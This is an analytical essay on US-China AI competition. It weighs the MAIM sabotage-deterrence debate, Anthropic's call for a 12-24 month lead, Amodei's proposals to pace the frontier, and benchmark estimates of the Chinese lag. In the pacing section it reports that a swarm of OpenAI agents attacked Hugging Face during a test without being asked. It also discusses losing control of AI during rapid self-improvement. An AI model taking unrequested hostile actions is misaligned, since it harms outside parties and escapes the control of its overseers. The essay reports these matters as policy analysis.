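Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that MAIM depends on countries being able to follow each other's progress, which is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. (Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers, which also published his reply with Khoja.) Developers would know more about their models than foreign spies, but MIRI points out that even they can't predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding software flaws, and that a model can improve considerably after its main training ends.

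Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of an attack would give states the leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis considers this circular, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish something it could detect only through those inspections. He thinks a state could avoid this problem by threatening targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, but governments would resist that kind of blackmail.

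Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not governments adopt MAIM. They add that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare ways to disrupt it. States could start with those tools and later agree on ways to verify where chips are, or let AI systems help inspect data centers. This mostly answers the charge of circularity, because a government can act on partial information at first and negotiate for more.

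A bid for dominance could still succeed if China can't see what American labs are doing, because it may miss a dangerous project. It may also attack a harmless one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* treats such a standoff as stable only if each side has enough visibility into the other's work and enough ability to sabotage it. If China could see into American labs but the United States couldn't see into Chinese ones, only the United States would have to fear sabotage.

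### Unclear red lines and the speed of the final stage

Even a well-informed rival has to decide when to act. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney contrast AI with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. An AI project can advance in small steps, none of which seems worth a war. They call this "salami slicing".

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that they do propose a red line, a large-scale intelligence recursion, and that deterrence does not need precise lines. For example, American generals have suggested that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on its infrastructure. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, but no rival has tested the threshold.

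That example counts against MAIM as well. Wildeford and Delaney cite the same threat, from the 2018 American nuclear posture review, as a reason China might not dare to sabotage American AI projects. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid, it may also protect data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja would have to explain why ambiguity deters the builder of superintelligence more than it deters the saboteur. Their best answer is probably that China would accept a greater risk to avoid being dominated than to damage the American grid in peacetime.

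A red line at full automation also leaves little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja cite Abecassis's worry that a recursion could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, and reply that most projections range from months to years, long enough for rivals to interfere. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, finds that MAIM works best when progress is neither too fast nor too slow. If it is too fast, it takes China by surprise, and if it is too slow, the United States may never gain a decisive lead that China needs to prevent.

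Michael Mazarr, one of the RAND critics, argued in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* in early 2026 that superintelligence will come slowly, through many small steps, and reach some fields long before others. He says scientists will have to confirm its discoveries and factories will have to build its designs, which could take years. He therefore thinks no single moment will offer anyone complete dominance, so nobody will need to start a war to prevent it. He is disputing the danger that MAIM is meant to address, and if he is right, a decisive American lead is also unlikely.

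A very fast recursion would favor an American bid most, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect that the builder would then lose control of the AI. The builder could slow down and have people check each new generation of AI, though that would give rivals more time to notice the project and sabotage it.

MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in large data centers. Outsiders can monitor these far more easily than research. But every leading AI company already depends on large data centers, so governments would have to restrict a major industry before the danger was obvious. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that inspections could help states enforce earlier limits, but would not make such limits a condition for deterrence.

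### Dispersed and hardened data centers

A government that expected sabotage could spread AI training across many sites or put its data centers underground. Wildeford and Delaney note that it could also rebuild what it lost or move the work elsewhere. Mazarr thinks neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

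Hendrycks and Khoja respond that protecting today's projects against every kind of attack would take a lot of time and money and make the projects less competitive. They also regard heavy protection as a warning that a state intends to ignore its rivals' objections, which might lead those rivals to act before construction was finished.

This answer is good for the near term but may not remain so. A reader commenting on Delaney's review observes that if training becomes about three times cheaper every year, a model that costs $1 billion to train would cost about $4 million five years later. A government could hide a project of that size. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM will last only for some years, until states can move to a system with better verification, so they don't claim that vulnerability is permanent. Cheap training would also help China, which makes a large American lead less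 likely, although whoever has more chips could still run more copies of the resulting AI.

Protecting projects only against hacking and covert sabotage might be worse than not protecting them at all. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become very resistant to these methods, deterrence would depend on ballistic attacks alone and become dangerously unstable. In the worked example, China would lose the option that cost only 4 units and have to choose between missiles and doing nothing. For this reason, Hendrycks and colleagues want to preserve the less violent options, and they recommend building data centers in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

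Mazarr recommends the opposite. His "Resilient Equilibrium" combines promises not to attack each other's AI projects with better intelligence, continued investment, and hidden, dispersed and hardened infrastructure. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller also propose a more resilient AI industry as a way to deter conflict. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of Cold War deterrence. MAD was stable because both sides could retaliate after an attack, so neither gained by striking first. A state that relies on MAIM must strike before its rival finishes.

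Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM involves preemption, not retaliation, and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They think it is a mistake to judge MAIM by the standards of MAD. This answers some criticisms, such as the objection that a victim may not know who sabotaged its project, because sabotage harms the project whether or not anyone identifies the attacker. But it doesn't remove the time pressure. A country that can only preempt may not be able to wait and check whether a warning is false, as it could if it were still able to retaliate after an attack.

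Mazarr's plan would also worry China because a hardened American program that stays ahead and hides part of its infrastructure looks much like preparation for a bid for dominance. His promise of restraint has to overcome that impression, and he concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to be enough.

### Whether the threats would lead to war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expect both sides to watch each other with near-paranoid intensity. They warn, as Mazarr quotes them, of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja object that critics blame MAIM for dangers the race itself creates. They consider sabotaging a bid for total dominance self-defense, because the bid is the aggressive act. Most people don't see it that way yet, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

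They are right that China might attack an American project even if nobody had proposed MAIM. But whether an attack is justified has little bearing on how the United States would respond. Delaney notes in a footnote that China does not seem to have long-range missiles that the United States would recognize in flight as non-nuclear. American commanders might therefore mistake a conventional strike on a data center for the start of a nuclear war. That raises the chance of escalation in the rival's inequality and makes Chinese leaders less likely to order the strike. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that Chinese leaders might prefer some risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

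Gradual escalation could reduce the danger, because a state that starts with cyberattacks gives the other side time to understand the warning and negotiate. But the other side can also use that time to repair the damage and improve its defenses. Slower escalation is therefore safer, but less likely to stop a project that needs only a few more months.

### Competition without dominance

Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an American bid for dominance, but they want the United States to compete. They recommend making more AI chips domestically, because a Chinese attack on Taiwan could cut off the supply. They also recommend using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces. They support export controls and close tracking of chips, chiefly to keep advanced AI away from terrorists and rogue states. These policies are compatible with deterrence in principle, because a country can have the largest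 economy and the best conventional army without being able to dictate to a nuclear power.

The policies can work against each other. Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, because Russia can't otherwise compete. Export controls that left China without enough chips would put it in a similar position. China might also hold back because it expects to catch up soon after the Americans build AGI, and controls make catching up less likely. In the worked example, raising the American chance of success from 30% to 35% was enough to make missile strikes worthwhile.

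Security raises a similar problem, because labs have to keep their models away from terrorists, but deterrence works better if Chinese intelligence can see what the labs are doing. Delaney concludes that supporters of MAIM shouldn't aim for security level 5, roughly the level that Aschenbrenner wants. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, defending the original paper, even suggested that stealing a model's weights is a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. A lab could perhaps stop terrorists without stopping China, since terrorists have far fewer resources, but few American politicians would want to defend that policy in public.

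TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, doesn't make MAIM sound very mutual. It describes MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and to restrict rivals' ambitions. A Chinese official who read the article could see a plan to keep the American lead and forbid China to close it. The arrangement is mutual only if the United States accepts that China may threaten American projects too. Hendrycks and colleagues do accept this in their original paper, and they may have worded the TIME article differently to persuade American readers.

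### Putting numbers on the standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues make two claims that critics often confuse. One is that rivals already would stop a bid for dominance, and the other is that governments should keep it that way. Delaney separates them and estimates the first:

| Premise | His probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States develops superintelligence | about 70% |
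| If so, Chinese attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
| If both are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | about 60% |

Together these come to about 25%. Delaney describes this as the chance that the standoff slows AI development by six months or more. By his definitions, though, such a delay requires only the first two premises, which multiply to 42%. The 25% is the chance that China delays the project and the United States then backs down.

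Others who responded to the review gave different estimates. One commenter put the three premises at 90%, 95% and 70% for low-level sabotage such as cyberattacks, or about 60% overall, but gave China only a 20% chance of resorting to extreme measures. Another thought 70% was too high for the first premise, because elderly party leaders would find the idea of superintelligence outlandish and Chinese technology companies would keep assuring them that the country was close behind. None of these people has data, so the numbers are mainly useful for showing where they disagree.

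Delaney's other 75% includes cases in which China isn't worried because it is keeping up, so it is not the chance that the United States becomes dominant. Once China does expect to lose its power, his numbers imply a 36% chance that sabotage works and the Americans back down. If theft is no problem, that leaves 64% for the third factor in the chain, the chance of using the lead in time. With the other factors at 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, as in the original example, the odds of a decisive lead are about 20%.

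The original paper implies lower odds. Suppose an American project is 90% likely to be first and 90% likely to have a long enough lead. At full speed, it might have a 50% chance of finishing before sabotage stops it and, on the reading above, a 5–20% chance of keeping control. The odds of a decisive lead are then about 2–8%. At a slower pace, the chance of keeping control might be 80%, but if sabotage is 80–95% likely to stop the project, the odds are still only about 3–13%. These ranges are a reader's inference.

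The odds would be low even if MAIM were wrong. If nobody sabotaged the full-speed project, a 20% chance of control would still limit the odds to 16%. To reach 40%, someone has to think control is more likely and sabotage less certain than the paper suggests. For example, multiplying 90% for each of the first two factors by Delaney's 64% for the third and an 80% chance of control gives 41%.

The advice in *Superintelligence Strategy* should therefore make little difference to the odds of a decisive lead for now. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would stop a bid for dominance even if governments ignored the advice. They hope it will make the confrontation less likely to end in war. The advice matters more for the odds later, if better protection or cheaper training would otherwise let a country build superintelligence where nobody could interfere.

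To judge whether the standoff is worth having, Delaney compares the value of a future that the United States and China share with that of a future under American dominance, each multiplied by the chance of solving alignment. Suppose the shared future is worth 70 and the American one 100, and that a joint slowdown raises the chance of solving alignment from 40% to 60%. The standoff is then worth 42 and an unopposed American race 40. A 5% risk that the standoff ends in a war, valued at zero, would lower its value to just under 40. Readers who think alignment is nearly impossible in a hurry will strongly prefer the standoff, while those who value a nuclear war at far below zero will want to avoid sabotage even if that means a faster race.

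## Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028: a lead of 12 to 24 months

In *2028*, Anthropic asks for a lead of one to two years and presents it as a source of safety and bargaining power. It doesn't discuss the danger Hendrycks and colleagues fear, that a lead could be so large that rivals would rather attack than live with it. Anthropic expects "transformative AI", its name here for what Amodei calls powerful AI, to have arrived by 2028. It describes two versions of that year and the American policies that would lead to each, but doesn't give either a probability.

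### The two versions of 2028

In the scenario Anthropic wants, policymakers have tightened the chip controls, disrupted distillation and helped American AI spread at home and abroad. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American lab makes an advance as big as Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 model that can find and combine software flaws by itself, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese companies no longer compete for customers outside a narrow group of autocracies.

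In the other scenario, policymakers leave the gaps open or loosen the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China gets more out of them because the government pushes companies and the army to adopt them quickly. Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centers in much of the developing world. They can spare older Chinese chips for export because American chips, whether licensed, smuggled or rented abroad, help serve the market at home. Anthropic thinks a lead of a few months would then give the democracies no security advantage over China in AI, even though they developed it first.

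Anthropic's introduction to the paper is more alarming than the paper. The introduction describes Chinese labs catching up and "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself they are still slightly behind. Outcomes between the two scenarios are also possible. Congress could pass every measure and get a lead of only eight months, so the chances of the good and bad scenarios don't add up to 100%.

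Anthropic blames smuggling, overseas data centers and distillation for keeping Chinese labs close to American ones. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Anthropic also cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asia. Current controls don't prevent this because they cover chip sales, not remote use. The House voted 369–22 in January 2026 to close that loophole, but the Senate had not passed the bill when the paper came out. Chinese labs distill American models by opening thousands of fraudulent accounts and collecting the models' answers. Using those answers takes a fair amount of computing power, so Anthropic expects stricter chip controls to hinder distillation too.

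### What the compute figures measure

The paper's case rests on computing power, or compute. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product roadmaps and a separate study of what stricter controls would achieve:

| Projection, as Anthropic reports it | American advantage | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 | 25x | Output of two companies |
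| Huawei produces 2% of Nvidia's computing power in 2027 | 50x | Output of two companies |
| The United States has about 11 times as much compute if it tightens its controls | 11x | Compute available to the United States and to China's AI sector |

The Huawei percentages depend on roadmaps, and companies often miss their plans. The percentages also exclude other Chinese chipmakers, every American chip that China buys, smuggles or rents, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. The elevenfold figure is closer to what Anthropic needs because it covers compute that labs can use. But it is based on a scenario in which Washington has already followed much of Anthropic's advice, so it is a poor measure of the advantage in 2026.

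Anthropic doesn't explain how it got from these figures to 12 to 24 months, but a rough conversion gives a similar range. On Aschenbrenner's trends, compute and algorithms together improve about tenfold a year. If Chinese labs have equally good algorithms and their compute grows as fast as America's, an elevenfold disadvantage in compute puts them a little over 12 months behind. If the controls freeze China's supply of compute, its labs can catch up only through better algorithms. They would need about 21 months to match what the Americans have today if algorithms cut costs fourfold a year, as Amodei guessed in January 2025.

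This assumes that both countries divide their compute among labs in the same way. If China gave half of its supply to a single project while the largest American lab had a fifth of America's, the elevenfold advantage would shrink to 4.4x, a lead of about eight months at tenfold progress a year. The American companies could pool their compute, but that would take something like the government project Aschenbrenner predicted.

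### From more chips to a growing lead

If both countries' compute supplies grow equally fast and both use the same algorithms, the American advantage in compute keeps the United States about a year ahead indefinitely. For the lead to grow, the United States also has to get better algorithms.

Anthropic expects a compute advantage to become an algorithmic advantage and then "a durable lead in AI itself". Labs find better training methods by running experiments, which take compute, so the side with more chips makes more discoveries. Each discovery then lets it do more with the chips it has. Once AI models do much of the research themselves, the side with more chips can also run more of them.

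Amodei had been less sure of this in October 2024, when he expected the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research to matter less than people imagine. By January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the loop had already started and that AI might be only one or two years from building its successor autonomously. That change of mind probably explains why *2028* expresses more confidence in a durable lead than his earlier essays did.

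For the lead to grow, the controls must hold, experiments must limit progress more than ideas do, and American discoveries must stay in America. The last condition is the hardest to defend. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* agrees that a shortage of compute holds back algorithmic progress. But it also says AI companies constantly take each other's advances by hiring researchers, reading papers and talking to rival models, and it gives this as the reason the big companies in both countries are within a year or so of each other. If every discovery leaks within a year, the algorithmic part of the lead cannot exceed a year.

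ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* calls all of this copying "drafting", a cycling term for saving energy by riding close behind someone else. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without drafting. Anthropic's proposals would stop only some of it, since Chinese engineers could still read blog posts. Even ending all drafting would barely bring the lead into Anthropic's range of 12 to 24 months, so a lead of 18 or 24 months would also require the chip controls to slow China much more than they have so far.

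### Bargaining power or dominance

Anthropic calls a lead of this size "enormously advantageous". It expects the lead to deter aggression and give Washington leverage to win Beijing's cooperation on AI governance, trade and strategic competition. It never claims that the lead would let the United States dominate China, and the need for leverage implies that Beijing could still refuse. The lead is about as long as the one Aschenbrenner calls healthy, but its purpose is closer to that of the entente strategy.

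Amodei's own essays make stronger claims. In January he asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" with a population of 50 million, and warned that a dictator or rogue company controlling it might gain "decisive or dominant power over the world as a whole". In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he writes that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing World War II Marines.

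More than four centuries separate those two armies. Even at the pace of weapons development that Aschenbrenner expects, three years would bring only about 30 years of progress, roughly the gap in the Gulf War. The comparison is therefore better evidence of Amodei's view than of what a three-year lead would do. He seems to think three years would be decisive, and *2028* calls for a lead one-third to two-thirds as long.

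But Anthropic also asks for a lead that keeps growing. A lead of 18 months in 2028 that grew by six months a year would reach three years in 2031. A plan for bargaining power could therefore lead to dominance without anyone choosing it. Chinese leaders could make the same calculation, which gives them some reason to sabotage American AI even if they believe everything Anthropic says about its intentions.

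### The odds the wording implies

Anthropic writes that if the United States and its allies act now, it "may be possible to lock in" the lead. Elsewhere it says more firmly that policymakers can achieve the good scenario. A reader might infer a 40–70% chance of a 12-to-24-month lead if the government follows the advice. Anthropic says the bad scenario "happens" if policymakers don't build on the existing lead, which suggests about a 5–15% chance of a 12-to-24-month lead without new measures.

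These are the odds of a large lead, which may not be decisive. The policy odds of a decisive lead are about 4–20%, and the status quo odds are about 1–4%. These estimates assume that a lead of this length has a 20–40% chance of being decisive and a 70–80% chance of surviving theft and sabotage until the Americans can use it, and that they have an 80–90% chance of keeping control of the AI. All of these percentages are a reader's inferences. The estimate for control reflects Amodei's view in *The Adolescence of Technology* that misalignment is a real risk, though nobody can show from first principles that it is even probable.

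Two of the more confident phrases in these texts are easy to misread as odds of a decisive American lead. Anthropic sees "a high likelihood" that people will look back on 2026 as the breakaway opportunity for American AI, but the United States could still miss that opportunity. Amodei wrote in January that "our odds are good", but he meant humanity's odds of overcoming the risks of AI, and he said in the same essay that nothing in it was meant to convey even likelihood.

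By September, the government had followed only part of the advice. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Trump was keeping controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China somewhat weaker ones. His administration had avoided harsher measures against smuggling in Southeast Asia and hadn't sanctioned companies for distillation, partly because China could respond by restricting rare earths, which American weapons manufacturers need. Anthropic had said in July that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026). If there is a one-in-four chance that Washington adopts the whole program, the forecast for a decisive lead is about 2–8%.

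### Always two years away

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding criticizes the paper's deadline in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, published in his newsletter ChinAI. He complains that people in AI governance have told him since 2017 that AGI is two years away, and sarcastically looks forward to next year's paper about the limited window before 2030. Amodei's forecasts give this complaint some support. In October 2024 he thought powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2026 he thought it could still be one to two years away.

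Transformative AI may still be coming even though its predicted date keeps moving, and AI improved enormously during those years. But the timing matters for policy because export controls work best in the short run. If transformative AI arrives in 2035, Chinese chipmakers have nine years to catch up instead of two. Anthropic anticipates this objection, arguing that Beijing began spending heavily on chips years before the controls and has little to show for it at the cutting edge. That is a fair point about the past decade, but the next decade could be different.

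Ding also disputes the assumption that new abilities spread almost immediately. Anthropic claims that a government could deploy a new model's ability to hack or coordinate drone swarms in "weeks, not years". But in Anthropic's own bad scenario, China gains the advantage with slightly worse models because it is better at getting institutions to use them, which would hardly matter if everybody could do so in weeks. Perhaps hacking tools spread quickly while factories change slowly. In that case, a 12-month lead could be very valuable in cyberwarfare but do little for the rest of the military balance.

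Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. He asks what the lead is in, how large it must be, how long it must last, and why models should count for so much more than manufacturing, energy or alliances. If AI does become powerful enough to make those unimportant, he sees no reason to assume that the United States will still control it. This is a good objection to the claim that a lead means dominance. It applies less to *2028*, which treats adoption, exports and political stability as separate fronts of the competition, although Anthropic still ranks models first.

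### A slowdown that must not cost the lead

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei asks AI companies to slow down for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors. And in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though nobody had asked them to. He proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access to every leading company, then agreed limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and finally whatever coordination with authoritarian governments is possible. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

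At Davos in January, he and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, were open to slowing down somewhat if Chinese firms agreed to do the same, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. By September he wanted the democracies to start without China.

The delay of a year or two that he wants is as long as the lead in Anthropic's good scenario in *2028*. If the leader slowed down while rivals carried on as before, as in Aschenbrenner's safety pause, a two-year delay would use up even the longest lead in that scenario.

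Amodei therefore can't safely assume that China will carry on as before, and he doesn't expect it to slow down voluntarily. He wants to slow it with chip controls, action against smuggling and a crackdown on distillation. NDTV quotes him as calling for a lead "as large as possible". He believes these measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" if the democracies execute them well (quoted in Sputnik's *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’*, 2026).

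So Amodei wants to widen the lead over China and use part of it to slow down at home. According to Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026), he accepts that the size of the lead limits how far the democracies can slow down on their own. A joint slowdown with China comes last in his plan. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four ascending levels of possible agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wants coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls" for chips.

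This would require very effective controls. If the Americans start six months ahead and make only one year's worth of ordinary progress over the next two years, the controls must limit China to the same amount of progress to keep the lead at six months. They must stop Chinese progress altogether to widen it to 18 months.

Chinese labs progress faster by learning from American models, so they also slow down when American labs release less. This drafting makes it easier for American labs to slow down without losing their lead. In ChinaTalk's example, American labs hold back each new model for an extra six months. Chinese labs then lose about six months of new models to learn from, and the real gap may not change much. ChinaTalk concludes that release delays could sustain or even widen the lead, while limits on compute or automated research would reduce it but probably not eliminate it. If unaided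 Chinese labs would be 13 to 14 months behind, as its figures suggest, a one-year American slowdown would just about fit within the lead, but a two-year slowdown would not unless tighter controls held China back further.

Pacing also weakens the mechanism in *2028*, in which extra chips produce a growing lead because AI models build their successors. The legislation that Amodei outlined in November includes "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which would restrain the same process. He can reply that a lead is worth more if the Americans keep control of the AI. In the original four-factor example, suppose that pacing raises the chance of keeping control from 0.7 to 0.9 and lowers the chance of a long enough lead from 0.5 to 0.4. The odds of a decisive lead would stay at about 16%, and a catastrophe would become less likely.

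### Asking China to cooperate

Beijing rejected the September essay within two days. KNBA's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who called such warnings fearmongering and an editorial in the state-run Global Times that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation would look like if Washington wants China's help with safety while denying it advanced chips.

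Anthropic's *2028* argues that China will engage more seriously when it is well behind. That may be true of a government that wants something only the leader can offer, but Amodei would withhold chips, the most obvious thing to offer, even while negotiating. The New Indian Express cites a game-theoretic model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leader pauses while the laggard sprints to catch up. In the model, this ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't make it more afraid. The newspaper complains that Amodei spends three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. Chip controls can still gain time, but Chinese leaders who learned more about incidents like the one at Hugging Face might want to slow down for their own reasons.

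Amodei's model for an agreement on pace is SALT, the Cold War talks that limited American and Soviet missiles. Each side could count the other's missiles by satellite, but a limit on the pace of AI research would raise the same verification problems as Katzke and Futerman's treaty.

### The charge of commercial interest

Several critics think the policy suits Anthropic too well. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial AI race and preparing to go public. A company in first place loses less from a general slowdown than the companies trying to overtake it. Chinese experts interviewed by the Global Times and quoted by Sputnik make a similar charge about the measures against China, although both outlets are state media with interests of their own.

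Amodei writes in November that Anthropic has often given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. It can point to its costly refusal to serve majority Chinese-owned firms anywhere in the world. In Senate testimony for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) said that no other leading AI company had done the same. But the ban would also make some commercial sense, because it makes distilling Anthropic's models harder for Chinese competitors. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of AI companies, thinks Anthropic's record is mixed (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He adds that Anthropic also encourages the others to race by staying in front to set an example on safety.

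A better defense is that people who don't sell AI models give similar advice. In Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends extending the American lead to allow more time for managing risks and to gain leverage over China. Its support makes the policy seem less self-interested, but doesn't show whether Anthropic's 12 to 24 months is realistic.

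## How large the American lead is and how large it would have to be

Anthropic's lead of 12 to 24 months is a goal for 2028. In 2026, most independent tests put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is fast. But four to eight months is less than the low end of Anthropic's range and at most a third of the two-year lead he considers healthy.

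### A gap of 2.7% or of eight months

In April 2026, Stanford University's annual AI Index put the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7%, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026). About two weeks later, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind.

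Two models can get similar scores on an easy test even if one is a long time behind the other. On one set of high school mathematics problems, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On PortBench, a test CAISI keeps private that involves rewriting a program in a different programming language, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On hard hacking puzzles, DeepSeek scored 32% and GPT-5.5 scored 71%.

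CAISI assumes that a model's chance of solving a task depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and finds the abilities that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

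On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its model was only about two months behind. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible, although it works for one of the two competing governments. CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a smaller gap than its earlier figure. It matched the Chinese model, released in June, with an American model from the previous December, and with one from February on cyber tasks.

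The UK AI Security Institute got similar results for hacking. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The institute put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for models from most of 2025. It made little effort to improve the Chinese models' performance, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. But the simulated networks have no active defenders, and the results cover only hacking.

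The research organization Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch AI tracks gaps between countries and the gap between open models, whose weights anyone can download, and closed models. Its *Open-weight models* lists a separate cyber comparison from October 2026.

| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models | About 8 months |
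| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 with American models | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two open Chinese models with closed models, cyber only | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models with closed models since January 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, cyber only | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI, national comparison | Chinese models with American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, range 4–14 |

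### Open models and countries

The four-month figure is the easiest to misuse, because it compares open models with closed ones rather than China with the United States. Alibaba keeps some of its Qwen models closed, so the comparison groups them with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It counts OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as an open model. In earlier years some of the best open models came from the American company Meta, so the lag then partly measured how far Meta was behind OpenAI.

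By 2026 the best open models were Chinese, which makes the two comparisons more alike, but they still cover different periods. Epoch's seven-month figure is an average since 2023, and the current national gap could be shorter.

Neither comparison includes models that companies haven't released. Anthropic's employees could use Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. One writer in ChinaTalk estimates that such delays add about two months to the American lead, because Chinese labs tend to release their models sooner. That is a single estimate, but the delays probably do increase the lead. Outsiders know even less about models that either country's military might be developing.

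### One model, several gaps

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks in the company's own tests. American and British government testers found it weaker than the best American models in cyber. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a corporate attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 real browser vulnerabilities. It never ran its own code on the target, which the best American models did in about 20 cases. The assessment doesn't estimate the gap in months, but in CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire puts K3 about six months behind in cyber.

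In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 calculated K3's lag behind the US frontier in several ways. K3 was about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index, which gives a lot of weight to agent tasks and short coding problems. On a preliminary ECI score, it was four to five months behind, or six months if one compares trend lines.

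All of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as K3. Whether a lead is decisive depends on how long China will take to match the best American model, because that is how long the Americans have to use it. From the ECI trends, scaling01 expected Chinese models to reach the level of Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of about 9 to 14 months. This forecast relies on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and assumes that the trends continue, but it suggests that the useful lead is somewhat longer than the usual figures.

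Gaps between model releases add more uncertainty. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the ECI. That falls between GPT-5, released eight months earlier, at 150.0 and Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, at 153.5. K2.6 is therefore five or eight months behind, depending on which model it is compared with. Epoch AI also gives K2.6's score an uncertainty range of almost 11 points, which is about nine months of progress at the recent pace. If the estimated lead changes by a month or two from one report to the next, the actual lead may not have changed.

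The measured gap also depends on whether the tests are public or private, because developers can train for a public test. The post *How far behind are open models?* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that some outside companies run open models badly, which would make the gap in private tests look too large. CAISI avoided that problem by running DeepSeek's weights itself, and still found an eight-month lag.

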